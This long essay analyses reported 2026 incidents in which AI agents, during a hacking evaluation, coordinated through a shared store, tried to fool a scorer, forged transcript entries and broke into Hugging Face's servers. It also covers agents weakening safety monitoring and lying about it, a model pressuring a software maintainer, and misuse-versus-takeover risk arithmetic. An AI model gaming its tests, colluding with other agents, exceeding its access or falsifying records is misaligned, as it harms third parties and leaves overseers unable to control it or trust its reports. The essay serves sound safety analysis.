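The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each task specifies a program and a flaw in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no route to the flag. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

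OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all fetch software from one shared store. The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access. OpenAI let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

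OpenAI had two more chances to intervene. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

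### Five days in July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with tasks and collaborate. The rest used the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, run with reduced safeguards.

Late on 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible, found a new way to leave messages in the store, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

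Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Most of what the agents did over the next four days was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

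On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent divided the cheating into projects and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to hack with easier ones. Others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to alter the records of their own actions.

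The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent extracted data from one of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI calculates that they went from controlling a single process to high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

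At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, other agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. An alert about those agents on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the connection with Hugging Face a day later.

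Altogether, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or nearly 60 each.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had a model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list each agent's apparent motives. The model listed several for most agents.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
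| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the classifications fit the messages on the board, where the main subject before the attack began was fooling the scorer.

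The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent acknowledged this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and carried on. A few declined. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as manipulation. The agents' scruples occasionally changed what they did, but in about 1,300 transcripts only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

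About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, which show a different command from the one the agent ran or a result that the command never produced. All the forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of the technique, but the researchers can't rule out better ones, since a good forgery would be hard to notice.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use other logs. This matters because a developer that can't trust its records would struggle to investigate the next incident.

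Even here, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer. They seldom reasoned about deceiving people, and the clearest examples of such deception are the bland descriptions they attached to malicious uploads. They also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which openly described the cheating in the same transcripts.

Cotra had also not expected the agents to do so much for one another. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators recruited agents near the end of their budgets. One volunteer still had a very large budget left. In its reasoning, it weighed what the others would learn against losing its own chance, and it went ahead after they urged it to.

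### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their evidence comes from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that week, 7 to 13 July, as the scope. Either way, the investigation did not cover the first message boards in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

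OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say they flagged any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

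The length of the transcripts was a larger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they noticed only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

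The findings about scale are the most reliable. In a check of 100 randomly chosen messages, the investigators' software identified the probable author of 99. The findings about motive are less reliable because they depend on Sol's interpretation of what other agents wrote while they worked.

### Other agents on other people's systems

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one case from June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November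 2026).

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Agents from Anthropic have behaved similarly. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

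The institute's staff then replayed the scenario to find out whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They told it that the target was real and unrelated to the test. It attacked just as often, even though it frequently said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes a misunderstanding less likely. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

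Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The replays can't show whether these models have better aims or are only better at recognising when somebody is watching, a difficulty Carlsmith predicted.

Anthropic found further cases in its own records. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case that could have been serious, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police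 objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

Agents from two companies, built on several different models, have shown the same tendency to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around, so it is hard to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as the fault of one unusual research model. But none of the other cases came close to it in scale or coordination. Companies also looked much harder for incidents after July, so the number of disclosures is weak evidence of whether misbehaviour became more common.

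### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Techdirt, a technology blog, and the journalist Eoin Higgins object to calling these agents "rogue". They stress how weak the restrictions on the agents were and hold OpenAI responsible. The word suggests that the agents escaped through no fault of their owners, but OpenAI bore some of the blame. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

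Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, similarly complained that OpenAI's first announcement put publicity ahead of apology. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* he also pointed out that hacking laws generally apply only when someone breaks in knowingly. If no human knew, it is unclear whether anyone committed a crime.

OpenAI's own findings support the critics. The company had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold.

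But weak restrictions explain only why the agents could get out. OpenAI traces their attempts to escape to how they were trained. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Some of this cheating earned high scores, so training reinforced it. The restrictions were also stronger than the critics suggest, because the agents got past them partly by finding flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

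Blame is therefore a separate question from what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI can be entirely responsible for an attack that its agents devised, but someone should still find out why they devised it.

On the definitions used here, the attack was an agent accident that came from misalignment. It wasn't quite a "rogue deployment" either, because OpenAI had launched these agents on purpose and stopped the tests soon after it investigated the alert. But it came close, because for more than a week OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, so it didn't know it needed to stop them.

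### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In a typical case of that earlier cheating, a single agent edited the checks on its code or opened a file of answers. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on projects that outlasted any one of them, and were researching how to hide evidence of what they had done. Cotra thinks that after another jump of this size, agents could be motivated to keep a hidden deployment going inside an AI company, which is the first step in the path to takeover she describes.

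The figure is an impression of how far agents' behaviour has moved, not a 50% chance of takeover. It also depends on what one counts, since the agents had come a long way in numbers and teamwork but had made no progress towards control of an army or an economy, which Cotra expects people to hand over later. Some of the jump came from the test conditions, because OpenAI had combined tens of thousands of agents with huge budgets, impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. The speed of the change is still alarming, as agents went from editing a file to breaking into a company in six months.

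Others draw similar conclusions without giving a number. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly an ordinary engineering matter. OpenAI did call the attack a "warning shot" and accepted that its models were approaching the level where real loss of control is possible. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

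The agents were trying to pass a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. Nothing in the published records suggests the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face or to rule anyone. This fits the idea of "bounded misalignment".

Yet two-thirds of the agents in the sample also sought equipment or credentials in general. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering whatever might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence in a far more realistic setting than a game of hide-and-seek, and it arose from a very modest goal. Sharadin is right that most goals don't call for extreme resources, but these agents had almost no honest way to succeed, so breaking into a company looked worthwhile.

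**Did they plan beyond the task?** The agents planned beyond their own part in it. They passed on notes before their runs ended, and some set up programs to send information to the board afterwards. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

This is roughly how Cotra imagines a rogue deployment sustaining itself, but the published accounts mention no agent that planned beyond the test or for any purpose except passing it. The objection that habits don't amount to a takeover is weaker now, because a shared board kept hundreds of agents working toward the same goal for days. It hasn't been refuted, because a takeover would require agents to continue for months or years after their original reason had gone.

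Nobody has properly checked whether the AIs resisted being stopped. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans and tampering with records, but not for resistance to shutdown.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, something Omohundro's chess robot would resist. The coordinators seem not to have prepared for the moment when they all stopped. When Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials, one agent decided to wait, and another told the board that the credentials no longer worked.

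However, removing the agents did not solve the problem for long. Agents had a new message board about a day after the tests resumed in July, and they had administrator access to the rebuilt store again by 13 July. These were mostly fresh agents, and OpenAI had erased the old messages, so they probably weren't carrying out a plan to return. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and seems to have learned the habit there. A security team faces much the same problem whether or not the agents planned to return. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in the October cases came closer to real resistance, but OpenAI did not describe them as trying to avoid being switched off.

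The 2026 incidents therefore support several of takeover researchers' once-speculative claims. Agents can conspire in large numbers, persuade one another to set aside their scruples, and falsify records without any human wanting them to. The incidents give much less support to the idea that agents have lasting aims of their own.

It also supports the view that misuse is the greater worry. OpenAI expects attackers to copy these groups of agents and use them deliberately, and criminals had begun to coordinate agents for theft by that summer. An attacker who wants a company's data can tell agents to steal it, and doesn't need them to misunderstand a test.

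### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR judged the risk low mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training good aims. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

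The review's verdict is compatible with the alarm raised by Cotra, who works at METR, because the review covers July's models and she is warning about what agents may be able to do by early 2027. The verdict depends on the models' limited capability, so it has to be reassessed with each new model. Anthropic released a more capable one, Claude Mythos 5.2, less than three weeks after the review.

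## Whether safeguards and second chances work better against misuse

METR judged that Anthropic's safeguards were only a small part of the reason the risk from misalignment was low. Safeguards against misuse are better regarded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects much of Anthropic's strategy but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

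People who fear takeover more than misuse often argue that safeguards and second chances work better against misuse. Companies can keep dangerous models from most people and watch for abuse, while governments protect potential targets. If all of this fails, society can learn from the disaster and make the next one harder to cause, but after a successful takeover nobody would have the power to apply the lesson. On this view, misuse may cause the first catastrophe, but people would recover from it.

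### One model under two names

A company can give different customers different amounts of access to a model, a middle option between releasing it to everybody and withholding it. This is called tiered release. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2 and to approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

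The split helps because a filter can use only the conversation to judge a request. Someone at a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to start an epidemic may ask how a virus infects lung cells, and their wording can be identical. An application also lets the company check the applicant's institution.

Filtering is also hard because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million users want a weapon, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly blocks 0.1% of everyone else. It stops 99 attackers but also blocks about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it blocks is dangerous. The company can't investigate them all carefully. If it loosens the filter to annoy fewer customers, more attackers get through. Moving the biologists to a separate tier makes this trade-off easier, because the company can then be strict with everyone else.

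Refusals have already hindered criminals by pushing the card thief of summer 2026 and the operator in Taiwan to older or weaker models, but neither gave up.

An approval process also lets in the kind of person who has been dangerous before. A biodefence laboratory like the one where Bruce Ivins worked would be a natural applicant for access to Mythos. Still, a few thousand approved users are much easier to monitor than 100 million.

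None of this does much about takeover, because the agents in Cotra's scenario work inside the company.

### How long the lead lasts

Access controls lose most of their value once a comparable open-weight model exists, because an attacker can use that instead.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best models are rough. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His figure covers all Chinese models, but it is a reasonable guide to the open-weight gap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Cotra's looser estimate of a couple of years is compatible with both.

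*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an update to the book of the same name, reports that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a state. If Chinese developers match Mythos within 12 months and publish their models' files, anyone with enough computing power could have a similar model by March 2027.

The gap could also widen or narrow. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that Chinese companies are falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder. Theft would narrow the gap, since a thief who copied a model's weights would have the newest abilities at once, without the company's filters. Security against theft is therefore also a safeguard against misuse.

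Laws can slow the spread of dangerous models, but only where a country can enforce them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outside testers examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Such a law in the United States might keep an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but it wouldn't bind a developer in China, and no government can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

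So keeping a model from the public mostly just delays public access to each new ability, perhaps by a year. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in a year.

### Fixing software and protecting bodies

A year is a long time in software. A developer can use that year to search a program for flaws with an AI model before criminals have one as good. Each fix is permanent, and sending it to every user costs almost nothing.

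Suppose a program has 40 flaws that a particular model can find, and each search has an even chance of finding each one. If the developer runs five searches and fixes every flaw they find, an average of 1.25 flaws remain. A criminal who later runs one search with the same model will find about 0.6 flaws on average, compared with 20 if the developer had done nothing. In this example, going first matters more than having a more capable model. But a stronger model might find another 40 flaws, and the developer would then have to repeat the process.

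Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe it as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis after the discovery of Mythos's abilities. The PHP flaws of October are a good example of security researchers finding vulnerabilities before criminals did.

The weak point in defence is getting security fixes installed. A fix does nothing for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated since 2015, and publishing it can lead attackers to the flaw. Companies are also giving attackers more targets. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core workings of American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. On balance, well-run organisations can probably keep pace with attackers if they have the same AI, but badly run ones are likely to have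 serious trouble, as is everybody in the first weeks after a new ability spreads.

Biology is much harder because vaccines and drugs can't be sent out like software patches. Amodei says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, but by then the disease had spread around the world.

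An outbreak that doubles every week grows from 100 cases to about 100,000 in ten weeks. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and inject it. Amodei suggests that regulators could accept simulations in place of some slow experiments, and that faster approval might help with biodefence. A seven-year process made ten times faster would still take more than eight months.

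Other physical defences work earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, which needs no new science. But an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check, and nearly all the companies in the study Amodei cites failed to do so. Routine testing of sewage or hospital patients could reveal a new disease sooner. If cases double weekly, detecting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 800 gains three weeks. Good masks and cleaner indoor air would slow the spread of a disease that nobody has identified yet, though installing the equipment to clean the air in a country's buildings takes years.

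Amodei thinks that serious cyber risks have already arrived and that biological ones may soon follow. If so, defenders are facing cyber risks, which they handle best, first, and have little time to prepare for biological risks, which they handle worst.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that go beyond aligning AI systems and limiting who has them. They call resilience the most neglected part of those defences.

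Resilience protects the target, so it works whatever model the attacker has. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will withstand a disruption whether the cause is a criminal's AI agent, a hostile state or an AI assistant's mistake. Some of these defences would be worth having even if no AI attack ever came. Cleaner air, for example, would reduce ordinary influenza.

The same worldview also holds that organisations change slowly, which is a problem for this plan. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that attackers escape this delay, but defenders do not. Resilience depends on hospitals, water companies and health ministries, which are among the slowest organisations to change. The plan's measures would help, but they require institutions to move faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

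Resilience would also help somewhat against AI systems that nobody directed. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept out OpenAI's agents as well as human thieves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, place themselves between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers. Many AI safety researchers see the summer's incidents as a crisis for alignment and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

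Their worry applies to resilience too. In Cotra's path to takeover, armies and companies hand control to AI systems voluntarily, so the systems don't have to break through any defences. And if defenders rely on the same models they are defending against, a fault in those models could disable the defence when it was needed. Having people run some vital services would guard against this, but it would be expensive, and competitors who automated everything would have lower costs.

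### Disasters that leave a second try

A society could recover from most of the misuse disasters that seem likely soon, though many of the victims would not. Banks can cancel stolen cards, and engineers can restore a power grid. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate, would be a disaster on the scale of a major war, but governments and laboratories would survive it and could act on what they learned.

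Some kinds of misuse would leave no second chance, such as releasing a disease that killed nearly everyone or using obedient AI to make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. As AI becomes more capable, more of these outcomes come within a malicious person's reach. So the claim that misuse is recoverable is much stronger for the next few years than for a world with superhuman AI, where takeover is most plausible.

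To recover from an attack, a society must also keep it from being repeated. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, and that attack became much harder to repeat. An attack that used an open-weight model might not leave time for such a fix. The model would still be on thousands of computers, and every other would-be attacker would learn from the news that the method worked. If defenders took a year to close the gap and imitators took a month to exploit it, society would have to survive several disasters before the fix was ready.

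### Whether a takeover attempt would give warning

In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) say that the expected result of building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods is human extinction, which would leave nobody to try again. But a failed takeover attempt would leave people in charge, so the argument about second chances depends on whether AI systems too weak to succeed would try anyway, and whether anyone would notice.

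There are good reasons to expect such attempts. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems would be clumsy enough to give themselves away. An agent with only one short run to reach its goal also can't gain by waiting for a better chance, which may partly explain why OpenAI's agents were so conspicuous in July. A hidden group of agents also needs computers, and whoever pays for them may notice.

However, Carlsmith also argues that a more capable system would know when to behave, so a clean record could mean either that the system is honest or that it behaves well only when it is useful to do so.

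The record so far partly supports both views. There was plenty of warning in 2026, but people were slow to notice and understand it. OpenAI's agents first got loose in May, but as Yudkowsky and colleagues point out, the public learned only in August how bad the summer's incidents had been.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems make ten takeover attempts over the years, each with a 5% chance of success. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 40%. If people notice half the failures, and prevent further attempts after the first one they notice, the chance falls to about 10%. Much of that reduction comes from acting on the warning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. Without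 such tools, people could do much less with a clear warning.

There may still be second chances against an AI takeover, because clumsy attempts are likely to come before competent ones. But the last chance may pass without anyone recognizing it. With misuse, a government can usually at least count the dead and see that something has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a set of precautions that shows how differently a company has to treat misuse and loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

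| Measure | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until the misuse filters improve | Misuse |
| Training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | Misuse, through theft of the weights, and takeover, through poor alignment |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model during further testing | Takeover |
| A trial 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps with research on more capable ones | Takeover |
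| Outside evaluators with nearly the access of employees | Both |

Anthropic has paused the release of its next model and separately delayed the start of training for a later one. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Neither measure affects the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

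A precaution against one danger can fail to reduce the other or even make it worse. While Anthropic withholds a finished model from the public, its own staff and agents can keep using it. A long pause in releases would therefore lengthen the private head start that worries Cotra, unless the company also restricted internal use, as it did with at least one model.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate, based on its modelling, that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and agents can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them when training begins.

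The waiting period does more, because it slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it while AI progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, Lifland's estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This doesn't independently confirm Lifland's result, because it uses the AI Futures Project's own model. In both cases the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

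According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure also leaves out the purpose of the delay, which is to have better security and alignment when training starts. A hundred people can do a lot in six weeks to protect a set of files from theft.

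They can do much less about alignment if Lifland is right that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says he will extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January. Anthropic can test whether its misuse filters are good enough by hiring people to try to get past them, but it has no comparable test for a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched.

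## Estimating which is likelier and which comes first

Safeguards make an attack less likely to succeed. Judging whether misuse or takeover is more likely also requires estimates of how often people attempt attacks, how soon AI systems could take over, and how likely they are to do it. Simple arithmetic is enough to combine these estimates and identify which matter most.

### Two constant rates

The yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe is roughly

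users × share who try in a year × chance that a try succeeds.

If 100 people try each year and one try in 10,000 succeeds, the world can expect 0.01 successes a year, or one a century.

Call this yearly rate m, and call the yearly rate of takeover t. If both rates stay constant and one of the two catastrophes does happen, misuse comes first with probability

m/(m + t).

The chance that misuse comes first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Similarly, if red buses arrive at random once an hour on average and blue buses twice an hour, the next bus is red one time in three, however long the wait. Annual rates of 1% for misuse and 2% for takeover give misuse the same one-in-three chance of coming first as rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, although the world is far more dangerous at the higher rates.

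The chance of takeover probably isn't the same every year, because most people who fear takeover think today's agents couldn't manage it. A more realistic calculation has to allow for a delay before takeover becomes possible.

### An example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 million people use capable agents. Each year one in a million of them tries to kill more than 50 people with an agent's help, and one try in 10,000 succeeds, so m is 0.01. Suppose also that takeover is impossible for three years and that t is 0.02 from then on.

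At a constant rate r, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − e⁻ʳᵀ, where e is about 2.718. In the first three years misuse is the only danger, and it has a 3.0% chance of causing a catastrophe. That leaves a 97.0% chance of reaching the fourth year without one.

Over the next seven years, the two rates add up to 0.03 per year, which gives an 18.9% chance of a catastrophe of either kind. Misuse accounts for a third of that and takeover for two-thirds. Multiplying by the 97.0% chance of reaching this period without a catastrophe gives 6.1% for misuse and 12.3% for takeover. Over the full ten years, misuse therefore comes first with probability 9.1% (3.0% plus 6.1%) and takeover with probability 12.3%. The chance that neither happens is about 79%.

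The risk of catastrophe from misuse begins three years before the risk from takeover, but the cumulative risk from takeover catches up a little after the sixth year. Misuse is therefore the likelier route over the next five years, while takeover is likelier over the next ten.

The result is very sensitive to the success rate:

| Tries that succeed | Misuse comes first within ten years | Takeover comes first within ten years |
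|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 7% |

The two are equally likely to come first if about one try in 7,500 succeeds.

Takeover's figure falls in the last row only because misuse usually happens first. If an attack that killed 50 people left everything else unchanged, takeover would have a 13.1% chance of happening within the ten years, whatever the success rate. Misuse would have a 9.5% chance in the middle row and a 63% chance in the last.

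The answer therefore depends on how often somebody trying to kill would succeed, which nobody has measured. Neither the laboratory trial with novices nor the reports of computer crime provide that rate. The share of users who would try is just as uncertain. The formula multiplies the two numbers, so a tenfold increase in either would have the same effect.

Righetti's estimate for epidemics shows how wide the uncertainty is. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. If the takeover risk is the same as in the example, misuse has about a 1% chance of coming first within ten years at the bottom of that range and more than a 70% chance at the top.

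Somebody unsure of the success rate should average the rows, weighted by how likely each seems, rather than pick the middle one. Suppose a person is 90% sure that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. The weighted average gives misuse a 7% chance of coming first, and nearly nine-tenths of that 7% comes from the case the person considers unlikely. Evidence ruling out the high success rate would reassure this person a great deal, while more evidence about the low one would hardly matter.

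The takeover numbers are guesses too, and the delay before a takeover could begin matters as much as the rate. If one could begin immediately inside an AI company, as Cotra's argument about private use suggests might be possible before long, takeover would have a 17% chance of coming first and misuse a 9% chance. With a seven-year delay, the chances would be about 5% for takeover and 9% for misuse.

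Some forecasts imply a much longer delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2047, assuming it happens this century. If takeover had to wait until then, it could not come first in the next ten years. But a hidden group of agents with access to an AI company's computers might not need to be better than people at every job to take over.

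### Counting only larger disasters

A misuse attack that kills 50 people is much more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. Raising the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe therefore excludes most misuse attacks, but it may not exclude any takeovers, since a takeover might meet a high threshold as well as a low one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one try in 1,000 kills more than 50 people, as in the last row of the table above. One in ten of these successful attacks kills more than 10,000 people, and one in 1,000 kills more than 800 million.

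| Deaths needed to count | Yearly rate of misuse | Misuse comes first | Takeover comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 0.1 | 61% | 7% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.01 | 9% | 12% |
| More than 800 million | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 13% |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the second, although the attackers and the AI systems are the same in both. Two people could agree on every fact about the coming decade and still disagree about which catastrophe would probably come first, because one uses "catastrophe" to mean a massacre and the other uses it to mean the end of civilisation.

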